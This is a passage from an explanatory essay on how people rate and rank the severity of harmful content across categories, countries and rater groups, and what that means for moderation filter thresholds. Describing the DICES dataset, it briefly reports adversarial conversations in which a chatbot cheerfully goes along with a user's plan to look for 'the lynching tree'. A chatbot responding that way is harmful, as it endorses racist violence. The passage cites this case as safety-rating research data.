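- how urgently someone needs to act
- how vulnerable the people harmed are
- whether the harm happens in public or in private

This framework helps explain why people might disagree about instructions for murder and suicide. A murder victim has no choice, which makes the murder instructions worse. But someone reading about suicide methods may be vulnerable and in immediate danger, which makes the suicide instructions worse. The participants split in much the same way over content that promotes self-injury and eating disorders. Some put it lower because viewers can choose whether to act on it, and ordinary users on average considered it less severe than the industry experts did. (Region may explain part of this gap, since all the ordinary users lived in North America and about half of the industry experts worked in South Asia.)

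The framework can't settle such disagreements because it doesn't weight its dimensions. It doesn't even rank public harm against private harm, because participants disagreed about which is worse. It also relies on the assumption that the reasons people give are a good guide to how harmful something is. Those reasons can depend heavily on personal history. One participant, a former deputy sheriff, considered pornography the most severe category because she associated it with violence, and no one else ranked it as highly severe.

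Sorting whole categories also doesn't show where the levels within them belong. The card for hate speech covered both slurs and encouragement of violence, so its position doesn't show how severe people consider medium hate. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the severity of individual posts, and they don't rank the categories or estimate how much worse one is than another. They also expect views of particular content to vary by culture. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) examine this variation in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* by comparing rankings from eight countries.

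### Combining levels from different categories

Operators and researchers often want one overall severity for a text that has a level in several categories. Adding or averaging the levels is tempting but unsound, because the numbers show only their order. Suppose text A is high in one category and safe in the other three, and text B is low in all four. Microsoft numbers safe, low, medium and high as 0, 2, 4 and 6:

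| | Levels | Sum if high is 6 | Sum if high is 10 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | High, safe, safe, safe | 6 | 10 | High |
| Text B | Low, low, low, low | 8 | 8 | Low |

With Microsoft's numbers, B comes out worse. If Microsoft had assigned 10 to "high", the levels would be in the same order but A would come out worse. The scale gives no reason to prefer either numbering. Averaging has the same problem, since it only divides both sums by four.

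To avoid this, Doshi uses the maximum-severity rule, which takes the highest level in any category as the overall level. A is then worse than B whatever numbers the levels are given, as long as they stay in order. A filter that blocks a text when any category reaches medium works the same way.

But the rule still assumes that levels match across categories. It ranks suicide instructions above murder instructions only because Microsoft rates the first high and the second medium. If Microsoft moved the line between medium and high violence down by one level on its longer scale, the rule would rank them equally. Operators who set a different threshold for each category can correct for such a mismatch, but only if they know how large it is.

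The rule has two other weaknesses. It gives a text that is medium in four categories the same overall level as a text that is medium in one, so Doshi separately reports how many categories apply. It also lets errors accumulate. If a classifier wrongly rates 5% of harmless texts as medium or higher in each category, and the errors are independent, a filter with four categories blocks 18.5% of harmless texts, and one with six blocks 26.5%.

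Even Doshi uses some averages, although the rubric treats severity as ordinal. The paper averages the three models' levels for each answer and, in a robustness check, averages levels across four categories. If two models assign a 5 and the third assigns a 0, the median is 5 but the average is 3.3, which suggests a moderate risk even though no model assigned a moderate level.

Ranking whole categories of harm runs into similar trouble. Vei and colleagues designed their AI Harmonics index to do this using only an order of severity, and tested it on 816 annotations of AI incidents. The order ranks the groups affected rather than the harms themselves. In their illustration, artists and content creators come lowest, at 1, and the general public comes highest, at 9. The index is the area under a curve built from these ranks and the share of a category's incidents that affect each group. It simplifies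 to:

index = (average rank of the groups affected − 0.5) ÷ number of groups.

The index is therefore a rescaled average of evenly spaced ranks, and it depends on the assumption about distances that Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. Political and economic harm scores higher than physical harm (0.85 versus 0.73) because it falls mostly on the groups at the top of the illustrative order, not because anyone judged it to be worse than injury. Swapping a few neighbouring groups barely changes the ranking of categories. But across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so the result depends largely on whose suffering one considers most serious.

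### Has anyone compared the same level across categories?

Researchers could test this directly by showing people pairs of items rated at the same level in different categories, such as medium violence and medium self-harm, and asking which is more harmful. If people chose each category about half the time, that would be some evidence that the levels match, at least for those people. No published study appears to have done this.

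Several studies come close to testing this. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, people compared 30 pairs of hazards and agreed with the assigned order in 93.3% of cases. But the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, so the comparison tested whether higher levels are worse, not whether hazards at the same level are equally severe. *HarmProfile* (2026) uses an AI model to compare pairs of harmful answers, but only within the same category.

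*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) uses three AI models to compare texts about different kinds of crime. The models' instructions give the most weight to explicit and graphic detail, then to physical violence, then to sexual content. These instructions largely determine in advance how the different kinds of harm rank against each other.

The study closest to this question is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather marked one end of the scale and a question about child trafficking marked the other. The ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the harm levels that the researchers had assigned when they generated the prompts, so people must have rated some prompts well above or below their assigned level. The correlation covers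 all the prompts together, so it can't show whether these gaps depend on the kind of harm. People also disagreed more about prompts with intermediate and high levels of harm, which is where operators are likely to set a threshold.

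## Do people in different countries rank harms in the same order?

People in different countries broadly agree about which harms are worst and which are mildest, but they can disagree sharply about particular kinds of content. Moving a filter's threshold can't correct for these disagreements.

The most direct evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, using one main language per country. About 200 participants came from each of Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant rated a random 33 of 66 kinds of harmful content, which ranged from clickbait to images of child exploitation, so each kind received about 100 ratings per country.

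Participants imagined seeing an example of each kind on Facebook, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects. They then said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much money Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. For both amounts, they could enter any number from zero up. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

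What counts as a large fine depends on a person's currency and idea of money, so the researchers rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. (They first capped the top 5% of answers, because some people entered fines as large as $100 quadrillion.) The formula is

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − person's lowest answer) ÷ (person's highest answer − person's lowest answer).

The severity of a kind of content in a country is the average of its mean rescaled fine and mean rescaled removal budget. Each country's ranking orders the 66 kinds of content by severity.

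### Broad agreement, large exceptions

The correlations between countries' rankings range from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. If these are Spearman correlations, the usual type for rankings, Egypt and Vietnam put roughly 27% of all pairs of kinds of harm in opposite orders, and India and the Philippines about 14%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of the pairs.

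Countries agreed more about the top and bottom of the ranking than about the middle. Clickbait came last or second to last in every country, and content that harms vulnerable groups such as children was generally near the top. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a kind of content can hardly rank near the top overall unless most countries put it there. The disagreement about the middle is still a problem for operators, because their thresholds probably fall there.

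For 18 of the 66 kinds of harm, the highest and lowest ranks across countries differed by at least 33 places. A rule that blocked the more severe half of each country's list would block each of these kinds in at least one country and allow it in another. The largest gap was 45 places, for the sexualisation of minors and for depictions of self-injury. The sale of marijuana had a gap of 43 places, ranking relatively high in Vietnam and Indonesia and relatively low in Brazil and the United States. Images of mutilated people had a gap of 39 places and ranked as more severe in Brazil and the United States than in Egypt.

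The researchers also sorted the 66 kinds into nine topics, three of which resemble categories in Microsoft's filter. This table gives the median rank of the content in each topic, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Country | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 27 | 31 | 39.5 |
| Egypt | 43 | 31.5 | 21.5 |
| India | 43 | 36.5 | 30.5 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 23.5 | 37.5 |
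| Philippines | 46 | 33 | 32 |
| Turkey | 41 | 28.5 | 37.5 |
| United States | 23 | 30 | 32 |
| Vietnam | 40 | 40.5 | 43.5 |

Americans and Brazilians rank violence as the most severe of the three harms, followed by self-harm and then sexual content, while Egyptians and Indians rank them in reverse. An operator who made the violence threshold stricter than the sexual content threshold to suit American users would be adjusting in the wrong direction for Egyptians. Some of the other differences, such as those in Vietnam, are tiny. The researchers acknowledge that their US-centred perspective probably influenced how they sorted the topics.

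### How much of the disagreement is real?

Some of the difference between countries' rankings is due to chance. Judging by a curve the researchers fitted to the US results, neighbouring kinds of harm in the middle of the ranking are only about 2,200 points apart on the 550,000-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 100,000 points, an average of 100 answers would have a standard error of 10,000, enough to move a kind of harm about five places up or down. Across eight countries, chance alone would then typically put about 13 places between its highest and lowest rank.

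On that assumption, gaps of 33 to 45 places are too large to be mostly noise, but they probably exaggerate the true differences. Noise also lowers correlations, so the true correlations between countries are probably somewhat higher than 0.63 to 0.89.

A real difference in rank may not reflect a difference in how harmful people consider the content. People may impose a larger fine for something that is a serious crime where they live, which could explain part of the gap for marijuana. People may also understand a scenario differently. Jiang and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know the consequences of anorexia may see a picture of it as just a picture of a thin person. They wrote the scenarios from an American perspective and had them translated. The survey has no evidence on why people answered as they did, and Jiang and colleagues warn against using cultural stereotypes to explain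 the differences.

### Free numbers and five-point answers

The answers also depended heavily on the format. In the United States, people rated images of child exploitation as the worst harm and clickbait as the mildest. On the five-point scale, their averages were 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of 1.88. When people could answer with any number, the averages were 258,633 and 17,453, a ratio of almost 15.

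Jiang and colleagues suggest that the five-point scale makes the differences look smaller because it has a ceiling. Someone who has rated animal abuse "extremely upsetting" cannot rate child abuse any higher. This is plausible, and filters have the same limitation, because they label everything above the last cut-point "high", however severe it is.

But neither ratio should be taken literally. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would change the first ratio from about 1.9 to 2.5. The second ratio depends on the rescaling. If someone's lowest fine is $100, for clickbait, and their highest is $200, for child exploitation, they rate the second as twice as bad, but the formula turns their answers into 0 and 550,000. The formula preserves ratios only for people whose lowest answer was zero.

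The two formats also used different questions, one about being upset and the others about money. A person might want Facebook to spend a lot of money removing a terrorist's instructions without finding them especially upsetting to read. Researchers would have to ask the same question in both formats to isolate the effect of the format.

Jiang and colleagues propose using severity ratings, for which people can choose any number, to calculate how many cases of spam are as severe as one case of child exploitation. Their data seem too dependent on the rescaling to support such ratios. The ranking of harms is better supported, although it also depends on the rescaling.

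### Similar curves do not show a shared scale

Severity rose roughly exponentially with rank in all eight countries. The exponential curves fit well, with an R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.95. The researchers regard this as a consistent pattern that could help platforms set priorities.

However, values sorted from lowest to highest always rise. An exponential curve would typically fit 66 sorted random numbers from a lognormal distribution (a skewed distribution whose logarithms follow a bell curve) with an R² of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. The good fit is therefore weak evidence of anything people share. Each country's curve also uses that country's own ranking, so two countries that ranked everything in opposite orders could still produce identical curves.

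The eight fitted curves differ in how far apart they place the mildest and most severe kinds of harm. On India's curve, the most severe kind is about 2.7 times as severe as the mildest, while on Vietnam's it is 7.5 times as severe.

The survey can't show whether cut-points match, either, because each person's fines are rescaled. Someone whose fines range from $0 to $10 gets the same rescaled answers as someone whose fines are all 1,000 times larger. If Turkish users considered every kind of content twice as harmful as American users did, and doubled all their fines, the results would be the same. Rescaling makes sense for comparing rankings, but it removes the information needed to compare levels.

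The researchers also grouped the countries into five clusters: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each alone. They suggest that platforms might moderate by country group, but the clusters barely separate. Their silhouette coefficient, which compares how close countries are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one, is 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. The United States also agrees more closely with the Philippines, which is in a different cluster (0.84), than Vietnam does with Indonesia, which is in the same one (0.81). These clusters are therefore a weak basis for local rules.

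### Harassment in fourteen places

For *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands. Participants imagined being the target of four kinds of harassment. For each kind, they rated on a scale of 1 to 5 their concern for their psychological wellbeing, personal safety and family reputation, and whether they would consider it sexual harassment.

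| Harassment | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Taking and sharing sexual photos without permission | 4.20 |
| Spreading malicious rumours | 3.42 |
| Sending malicious messages from fake accounts | 3.20 |
| Insults or disrespect | 2.93 |

Im, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2022) analysed the same survey in *Women's Perspectives on Harm and Justice after Online Harassment* and found that sexual photos came first and insults last on all four measures. These results pool all the countries, so they don't show that every country has the same order. The researchers also picked four scenarios that varied in severity, which are much easier to rank consistently than 66 kinds of content.

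Average ratings differed widely between countries, even though the overall order was clear. Across all four scenarios, the average harm rating ranged from 2.79 in the United States to 3.98 in Colombia. This 1.19-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between sexual photos and insults. Colombians may consider harassment more harmful than Americans do, or they may only choose higher numbers. Schoenebeck and colleagues urge substantial caution about comparing particular countries, partly because they recruited participants in different ways and people in some countries may be more stoical than in others.

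The differences between countries seem to depend partly on the kind of harm. Americans gave the lowest ratings overall, yet they were more inclined than people in some other countries to call the sharing of sexual photos sexual harassment. A general preference for low numbers would not easily explain this, because it should have lowered their ratings here too. Outside the United States, people were more worried about insults and rumours, especially the damage to their family's reputation.

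Translation might account for some of this. Im and colleagues wanted to ask about "sexual harm" and "physical harm", but the translated terms confused people in pilot tests, so they used "sexual harassment" and "personal safety" instead. People in different countries may understand "sexual harassment" somewhat differently, in which case they would have been rating different things rather than disagreeing about severity.

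Country predicted people's ratings better than gender or any other factor the researchers examined, but no factor explained more than 18% of the variation in any rating. Most of the variation was therefore between people in the same country, although some of it must be noise.

### Do people agree more about illness?

Health researchers, too, have long needed a common scale of severity, for example to compare the burden of blindness with that of depression. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, using disability weights from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death).

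Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, estimated these weights from the judgements of 13,902 people interviewed in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 who took part online. Participants read short, plain-language descriptions of the symptoms and everyday abilities of two imaginary people with different health problems, then chose the healthier one.

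The researchers turned these choices into a scale with a probit model. If A and B have health values a and b, the probability that someone chooses A as healthier is

P(A chosen) = Φ(a − b),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If a and b are equal, people choose A half the time. If a is higher by 1, they choose A 84% of the time. Participants never have to decide what "severe" means or pick a number.

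The model also puts every condition on one scale, which shows that named levels can match poorly across conditions. Mild alcohol use disorder has a weight of 0.259, while severe heart failure has a weight of 0.186. "Mild" and "severe" order the stages within each condition but are little help in comparing the two conditions. Medium violence and medium self-harm are hard to compare for the same reason.

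Salomon and colleagues compared the health values estimated from each survey with those estimated from all the surveys pooled. The correlation was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75 and the answers were noisiest. They took this as strong evidence against the popular view that such judgements vary widely between cultures.

These figures are much higher than the 0.63 to 0.89 for harmful content, but they aren't comparable, because Jiang and colleagues compared countries with each other, while Salomon and colleagues compared each survey with a pool that included it. If Jiang's published figures are Spearman correlations, comparing each of the eight countries with the average of all eight rankings would give correlations from 0.85 for Egypt to 0.95 for the Philippines. The difference in agreement between health states and harmful content is therefore smaller than it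 first appears.

Later health studies have mixed results. In *Disability weights for infectious diseases in four European countries*, the rank correlations between Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden are all at least 0.99. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) interviewed 677 people in a poor suburb of Cape Town, whose weights had a correlation of only about 0.66 with the global ones. An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.488 in Cape Town and 0.043 globally, perhaps because people in the suburb depend more on physical work. But participants also rated moderate loss of vision as worse than blindness, so some of the disagreement probably comes from confusion or noise.

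### Why health states might travel better

Salomon and colleagues suggest that people agree more about losses of health than about losses of welfare, or how much worse a person's life becomes. The same injury may make life much worse in a country without disability insurance. The researchers leave out much of the effect of such circumstances by asking only who is healthier. It is hard to see how a survey about offensive content could do the same, because the harm of a rumour about a woman's sex life depends on how her family and neighbours react. In some places they might attack her.

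Results from the Chinese province of Anhui fit this explanation. In *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) obtained weights from 39,446 questionnaires. These weights had a correlation of 0.87 with the global weights from the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study. But mild cannabis dependence had a weight of 0.405 in Anhui and 0.039 globally, and the Anhui weights for infertility were two to three times the global ones. The researchers connect these gaps to China's drug laws and to the importance of having children in Chinese tradition. People seem to agree less about a health problem when it also raises moral or social questions, as most harmful content does.

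The method probably explains some of the difference too. Choosing the healthier of two people is easier than inventing a fine, and the health surveys collected far more answers. Nobody appears to have run similar paired comparisons on harmful content in several countries, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the method.

Agreement between countries can also depend on whom researchers ask. Neethling and colleagues describe an earlier study in Zimbabwe in which local health professionals ranked 22 conditions much as the global study's experts had, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between these professionals and the Zimbabwean public was only 0.34. A company that hired only highly educated raters in each country might find similar agreement across borders and wrongly conclude that its users agreed too.

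Paired comparisons, like rescaled fines, don't show the absolute level of severity. The model uses only the difference between two health values, so adding the same amount to every value in one country wouldn't change any predicted choice. Two countries could therefore agree on every pair and still set different thresholds for "severe". Researchers need another source to fix the ends of the scale, and both the Anhui and Cape Town teams used the existing global weights.

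## Do raters who agree on the order use the levels in the same way?

Often they don't. Two raters can rank harms almost identically while one assigns mostly low levels and the other mostly high ones.

The clearest case is *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a small test of how language models treat disabled people. Four raters with experience of disability scored 175 English prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The prompts belonged to twelve categories, such as stereotyping, pity and dangerous advice. The raters ranked the categories in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so only one or two pairs of neighbouring categories could have swapped places. But their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, which means one rater gave at least half of the prompts a 4 or 5 while another gave at least half of them a 1 or 2.

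With only four raters, one unusually strict or lenient person could account for much of this gap. The researchers were among the raters, and developing the categories together may have helped them agree on the order. Agreement about individual prompts was weaker. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.632 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three questions about severity, each with the levels mild, moderate and severe. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own disability, which is hard to reconcile with near-identical rankings unless the differences were tiny.

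### Measuring how raters respond to severity

In the model that Mishra and colleagues use, the gap could come from how much harm the raters perceived (the perception function, f) or from how they turned it into a level (the response function, M). For rater j and an item with true severity V, the two functions are:

perceived severity = f_j(V)

P(rater j chooses level k or higher) = M_jk(perceived severity)

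The main restriction on M is that a rater who perceives more harm never becomes less likely to choose a high level.

Mishra and colleagues use two measures, each running from 0 to 1, to compare a rater's levels with reference labels of safe or unsafe for each item. They don't try to estimate the two functions.

Monotonic precision area (MPA) is meant to show whether each higher level marks more serious material. It uses the precision of a level, which is the share of the items at that level that the reference calls unsafe. Precision should rise from each level to the next. For each level s, one takes every lower level i and subtracts the highest precision found at any level up to i:

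MPA = sum over s and all i < s of [precision(s) − highest precision at levels 0 to i] ÷ largest possible sum

The largest possible sum is 4 on a four-level scale and 6 on a five-level one. The calculation skips levels that the rater never used, and a negative result counts as 0.

Weighted recall area (WRA) is meant to show whether the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones:

WRA = sum over s of [share of unsafe items at level s × share of safe items below level s]

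This works out as the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher level than a randomly chosen safe one.

### A small calculation

Suppose three raters grade ten items, numbered from mildest to worst, and items 6 to 10 are unsafe according to the reference. The raters agree on the order and differ only in their cut-points.

| Rater | Safe | Low | Medium | High | Items blocked from medium | MPA | WRA |
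|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6–8 | 9–10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–9 | 10 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| C | 1–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |

For rater B, the precision of the four levels is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The 0.5 is for "low", where two of the four items are unsafe. "Low" contributes 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 to the MPA sum. "Medium" contributes (1 − 0) + (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, and "high" contributes (1 − 0) + (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1) = 1.5. The total is 3.5, so MPA is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. For WRA, "low" contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, "medium" 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and "high" 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These add up to 0.84.

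Rater C rates every unsafe item higher than every safe one, yet has the lowest MPA. A rater gets the full score only if the lower two levels contain nothing unsafe and the upper two contain nothing safe, so MPA depends on where the cut-points lie as well as on the order. Raters B and C also have different scores, although a filter set to medium would block the same items under both. The two measures can show that raters use a scale differently, but not how far apart their cut-points are.

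In simulations with 30 raters and 1,000 items, Mishra and colleagues found that lowering a share of the scores reduced WRA considerably but MPA only a little. When raters instead gave 0 to most items and a random higher score to the severe ones, MPA fell sharply, while WRA and standard rank correlations barely moved. This is the main argument for MPA, since a rank correlation would make those raters look almost as informative as careful ones.

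### Thirty groups rating the same images

The first dataset Mishra and colleagues analysed is DIVE. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built it for *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) from 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with its prompt. They deliberately chose pairs on which trained raters had disagreed. DIVE's 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. They graded harm on five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

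Ratings of the same image could vary widely. One image, made from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", received 35 ratings: one 0, four 1s, fourteen 2s, ten 3s and six 4s. A filter that blocked images rated 3 or higher would block this one based on 16 of those ratings and allow it based on the other 19.

Differences between groups were modest by comparison. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher one than a man, where 50% means no difference. These differences can still change what gets blocked. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one ethnic group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Of the 450 images tagged for bias, they found 24 to 28 (about 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups.

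Mishra and colleagues first used trained raters' verdicts as the reference. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest MPA, although their WRA was similar to that of other groups. They separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups did, but their higher levels corresponded less reliably to greater harm under the trained raters' guidelines.

The pattern also depends on the kind of harm. This table gives the MPA of each ethnic group against the same reference.

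| Raters | Sexual images | Violent images | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters have the lowest MPA for sexual images but the second highest for violent ones. A general habit, such as choosing only the ends of the scale, would probably have lowered their MPA for every kind of harm, so the difference seems to be specific to sexual content. MPA differs more between kinds of harm than between groups. Every group's levels follow the guidelines much less closely for bias than for sexual images. Mishra and colleagues suggest this may be because bias is harder to judge objectively.

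One weakness is the small amount of data for each of the 30 small groups. DIVE has 31,980 usable ratings, or about one per group for each image, and each rater saw only about 50 images. A group's apparent use of the scale therefore combines the habits of about twenty people. A group could score poorly because its members use the levels differently from one another.

### A low score is a mismatch, not a bad rater

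Mishra and colleagues also compared the same ratings with the judgement of all the other crowd raters instead of the trained raters' verdicts. Groups of Black raters now had both the lowest MPA and the lowest WRA.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may perceive severity differently from a historically marginalised group, while the trained raters' guidelines may cover harms to that group well. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits how they built the crowd reference. The reference leaves out the group under evaluation, so for each group of Black raters it comes mostly from people who aren't Black. Any group with a distinctive view will score poorly against such a reference, whether or not its view is well founded.

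The second dataset contains online comments rated for toxicity, and its only reference is the crowd's ratings. Groups of raters who consider religion important had lower MPA, as did groups of LGBTQ+ raters. LGBTQ+ raters may recognise attacks on LGBTQ+ people better than most people do, so their lower MPA may well mean that the crowd missed some of these attacks. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, possibly because they knew the slang.

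Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. But they also recommend choosing the highest-scoring raters within every group, which has a similar risk. If an operator picks the Black raters who agree most closely with everyone else, the data still includes Black raters but loses some of the group's distinctive judgements.

### Experts and the crowd

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how far experts and ordinary raters can diverge on a single cut-point. It contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and a separate, more demographically balanced American group judged 350. Experts graded the degree of harm as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, but ordinary raters could answer only safe, unsafe or unsure.

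In the set of 350 conversations, the expert verdict and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34%. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The crowd therefore had a higher threshold for calling a conversation unsafe, even though a rater's yes to any one of 16 questions counted as a verdict of unsafe. The experts also define the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have flagged breaches of policy that ordinary people don't consider harmful.

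A majority vote can hide differences among raters. In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. A majority vote would probably flag the conversation if all the raters were Black and let it through if they were all White.

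Homan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the DICES ratings. Raters of every ethnicity responded to the degree of harm that experts had assigned, but South Asian and Indigenous raters were particularly sensitive to it. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the result for that group is tentative. If groups differ in sensitivity, the gap between them changes with the severity of the material, so moving every cut-point by the same amount won't close it.

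### Raters in 21 countries

Most of these comparisons are between groups in one country or on one recruitment platform. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a much wider dataset, with 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions. The raters graded 4,554 English social media comments on five levels, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 items, including five obviously harmless ones that served as attention checks. At least three people in every region rated each comment.

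*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found that average ratings differed between regions. The averages were 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and a group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Individual countries were further apart. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2 and China below 0.6, although an unusually large share of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50 years old.

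The highest and lowest regions differed by 0.39, less than half a level. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%, so where a rater lives does little to predict their ratings. These small geographic differences may still matter more to an operator than the percentages suggest, because individual strictness averages out with enough raters, but a country's overall strictness stays in the labels.

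Agreement was also weak within regions. On the reliability measure that Davani and colleagues used, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest. The ratio of the first to the second, introduced earlier with *GRASP*, was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36. It was 1.00 for the East Asian group, whose raters agreed with one another no more than with raters elsewhere. An operator who set one threshold for all four countries in that group would have no evidence that they form a unit.

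All the raters reported reading and writing English well, so the dataset can't show whether people would rate a translation into their own language at the same level. Fluent English speakers may also know American and British norms better than other people in their countries do, so the data may understate the differences between countries.

### The same posts in five English-speaking countries

Sharing a first or official language doesn't remove the differences. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset in which raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 posts as hate or not hate. All the raters read the same definition and examples. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority label became that country's label.

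All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain, and averaged 78.8%. In one case, most Australian and British raters labelled a post complaining about the attitude of Malay people as hate, while most raters in Singapore, where the post came from, did not.

Much of this disagreement would have occurred even if the countries did not differ. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels for each post, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on about 81% of posts. The average pair of countries agreed only about two percentage points less often than the random groups. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often, far more than chance would produce. But Lee and colleagues recruited through a different platform in Singapore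 than in the other countries, so differences between the platforms' users may explain part of the gap.

CREHate has only two labels, and so a single cut-point, but it offers some evidence about where that cut-point lies. Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether disagreements between two countries ran mostly in one direction, and the result was significant for eight of the ten pairs. In those pairs, one country labelled more posts as hate than the other did. Different cut-points would produce this pattern, but the countries also disagreed about what some posts meant. When the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, sarcasm was the most common likely reason for the dispute. A rater who misses the sarcasm in a post perceives a different amount of harm in it than a rater who notices it, even if both use the same cut-point.

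### Style, norms or both?

Average ratings can differ between countries because people find the content more or less harmful, which is a difference in norms, or because they have different habits in filling in scales, which survey researchers call response styles. People with an extreme response style favour the ends of a scale, and people with a middle response style avoid them. Mishra and colleagues note that the design of the scale matters too. An odd number of levels gives people a middle level to choose, while an even number, as on the scale of safe, low, medium and high, forces them to lean one way.

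Suppose three raters grade ten comments from 0 to 4. Raters A and B both see six as mild and four as harsh. Rater C sees one of those four as mild.

| Rater | Rating for mild | Rating for harsh | Average | Blocked from level 3 | Blocked from level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, favours the middle | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 4 | 0 |
| B, favours the ends | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 | 4 |
| C, favours the middle | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 0 |

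B and C have the same average, 0.2 below A's, but B differs from A only in style and C only in norms. B's style has no effect on a filter that blocks comments at level 3 and above, but a large effect on one that blocks only at level 4 and above. A different mix of comments can also reverse the gap between A and B. If four comments were mild and six were harsh, A would average 2.2 and B 2.4, so B would look stricter. Groups can differ in both style and norms, and separating the two requires a statistical model or some items that both groups are known to perceive alike.

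We also can't identify an extreme response style from the spread of ratings alone. In the D3CODE data, the standard deviation was 1.48 in the Arab countries and 1.19 in Oceania. An extreme response style would widen the spread, but a higher average usually does too when most ratings are near zero.

Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of "extremely offensive". Regional differences were smaller among these raters but still significant. Some of the difference between regions therefore probably came from different ideas of what the top level means. The definition covered only that level, so these raters still had to decide for themselves where the middle levels began.

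Davani and colleagues also found that people who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher offensiveness ratings. They conclude that moral values help explain the differences between regions. But they measured those values by asking people to rate, again on a numbered scale, how well statements described them. Someone who tends to pick high numbers would score high on both measures, and the main analysis doesn't correct for this. That tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have shown up in all six moral values, and only care and purity significantly helped to explain the regional differences.

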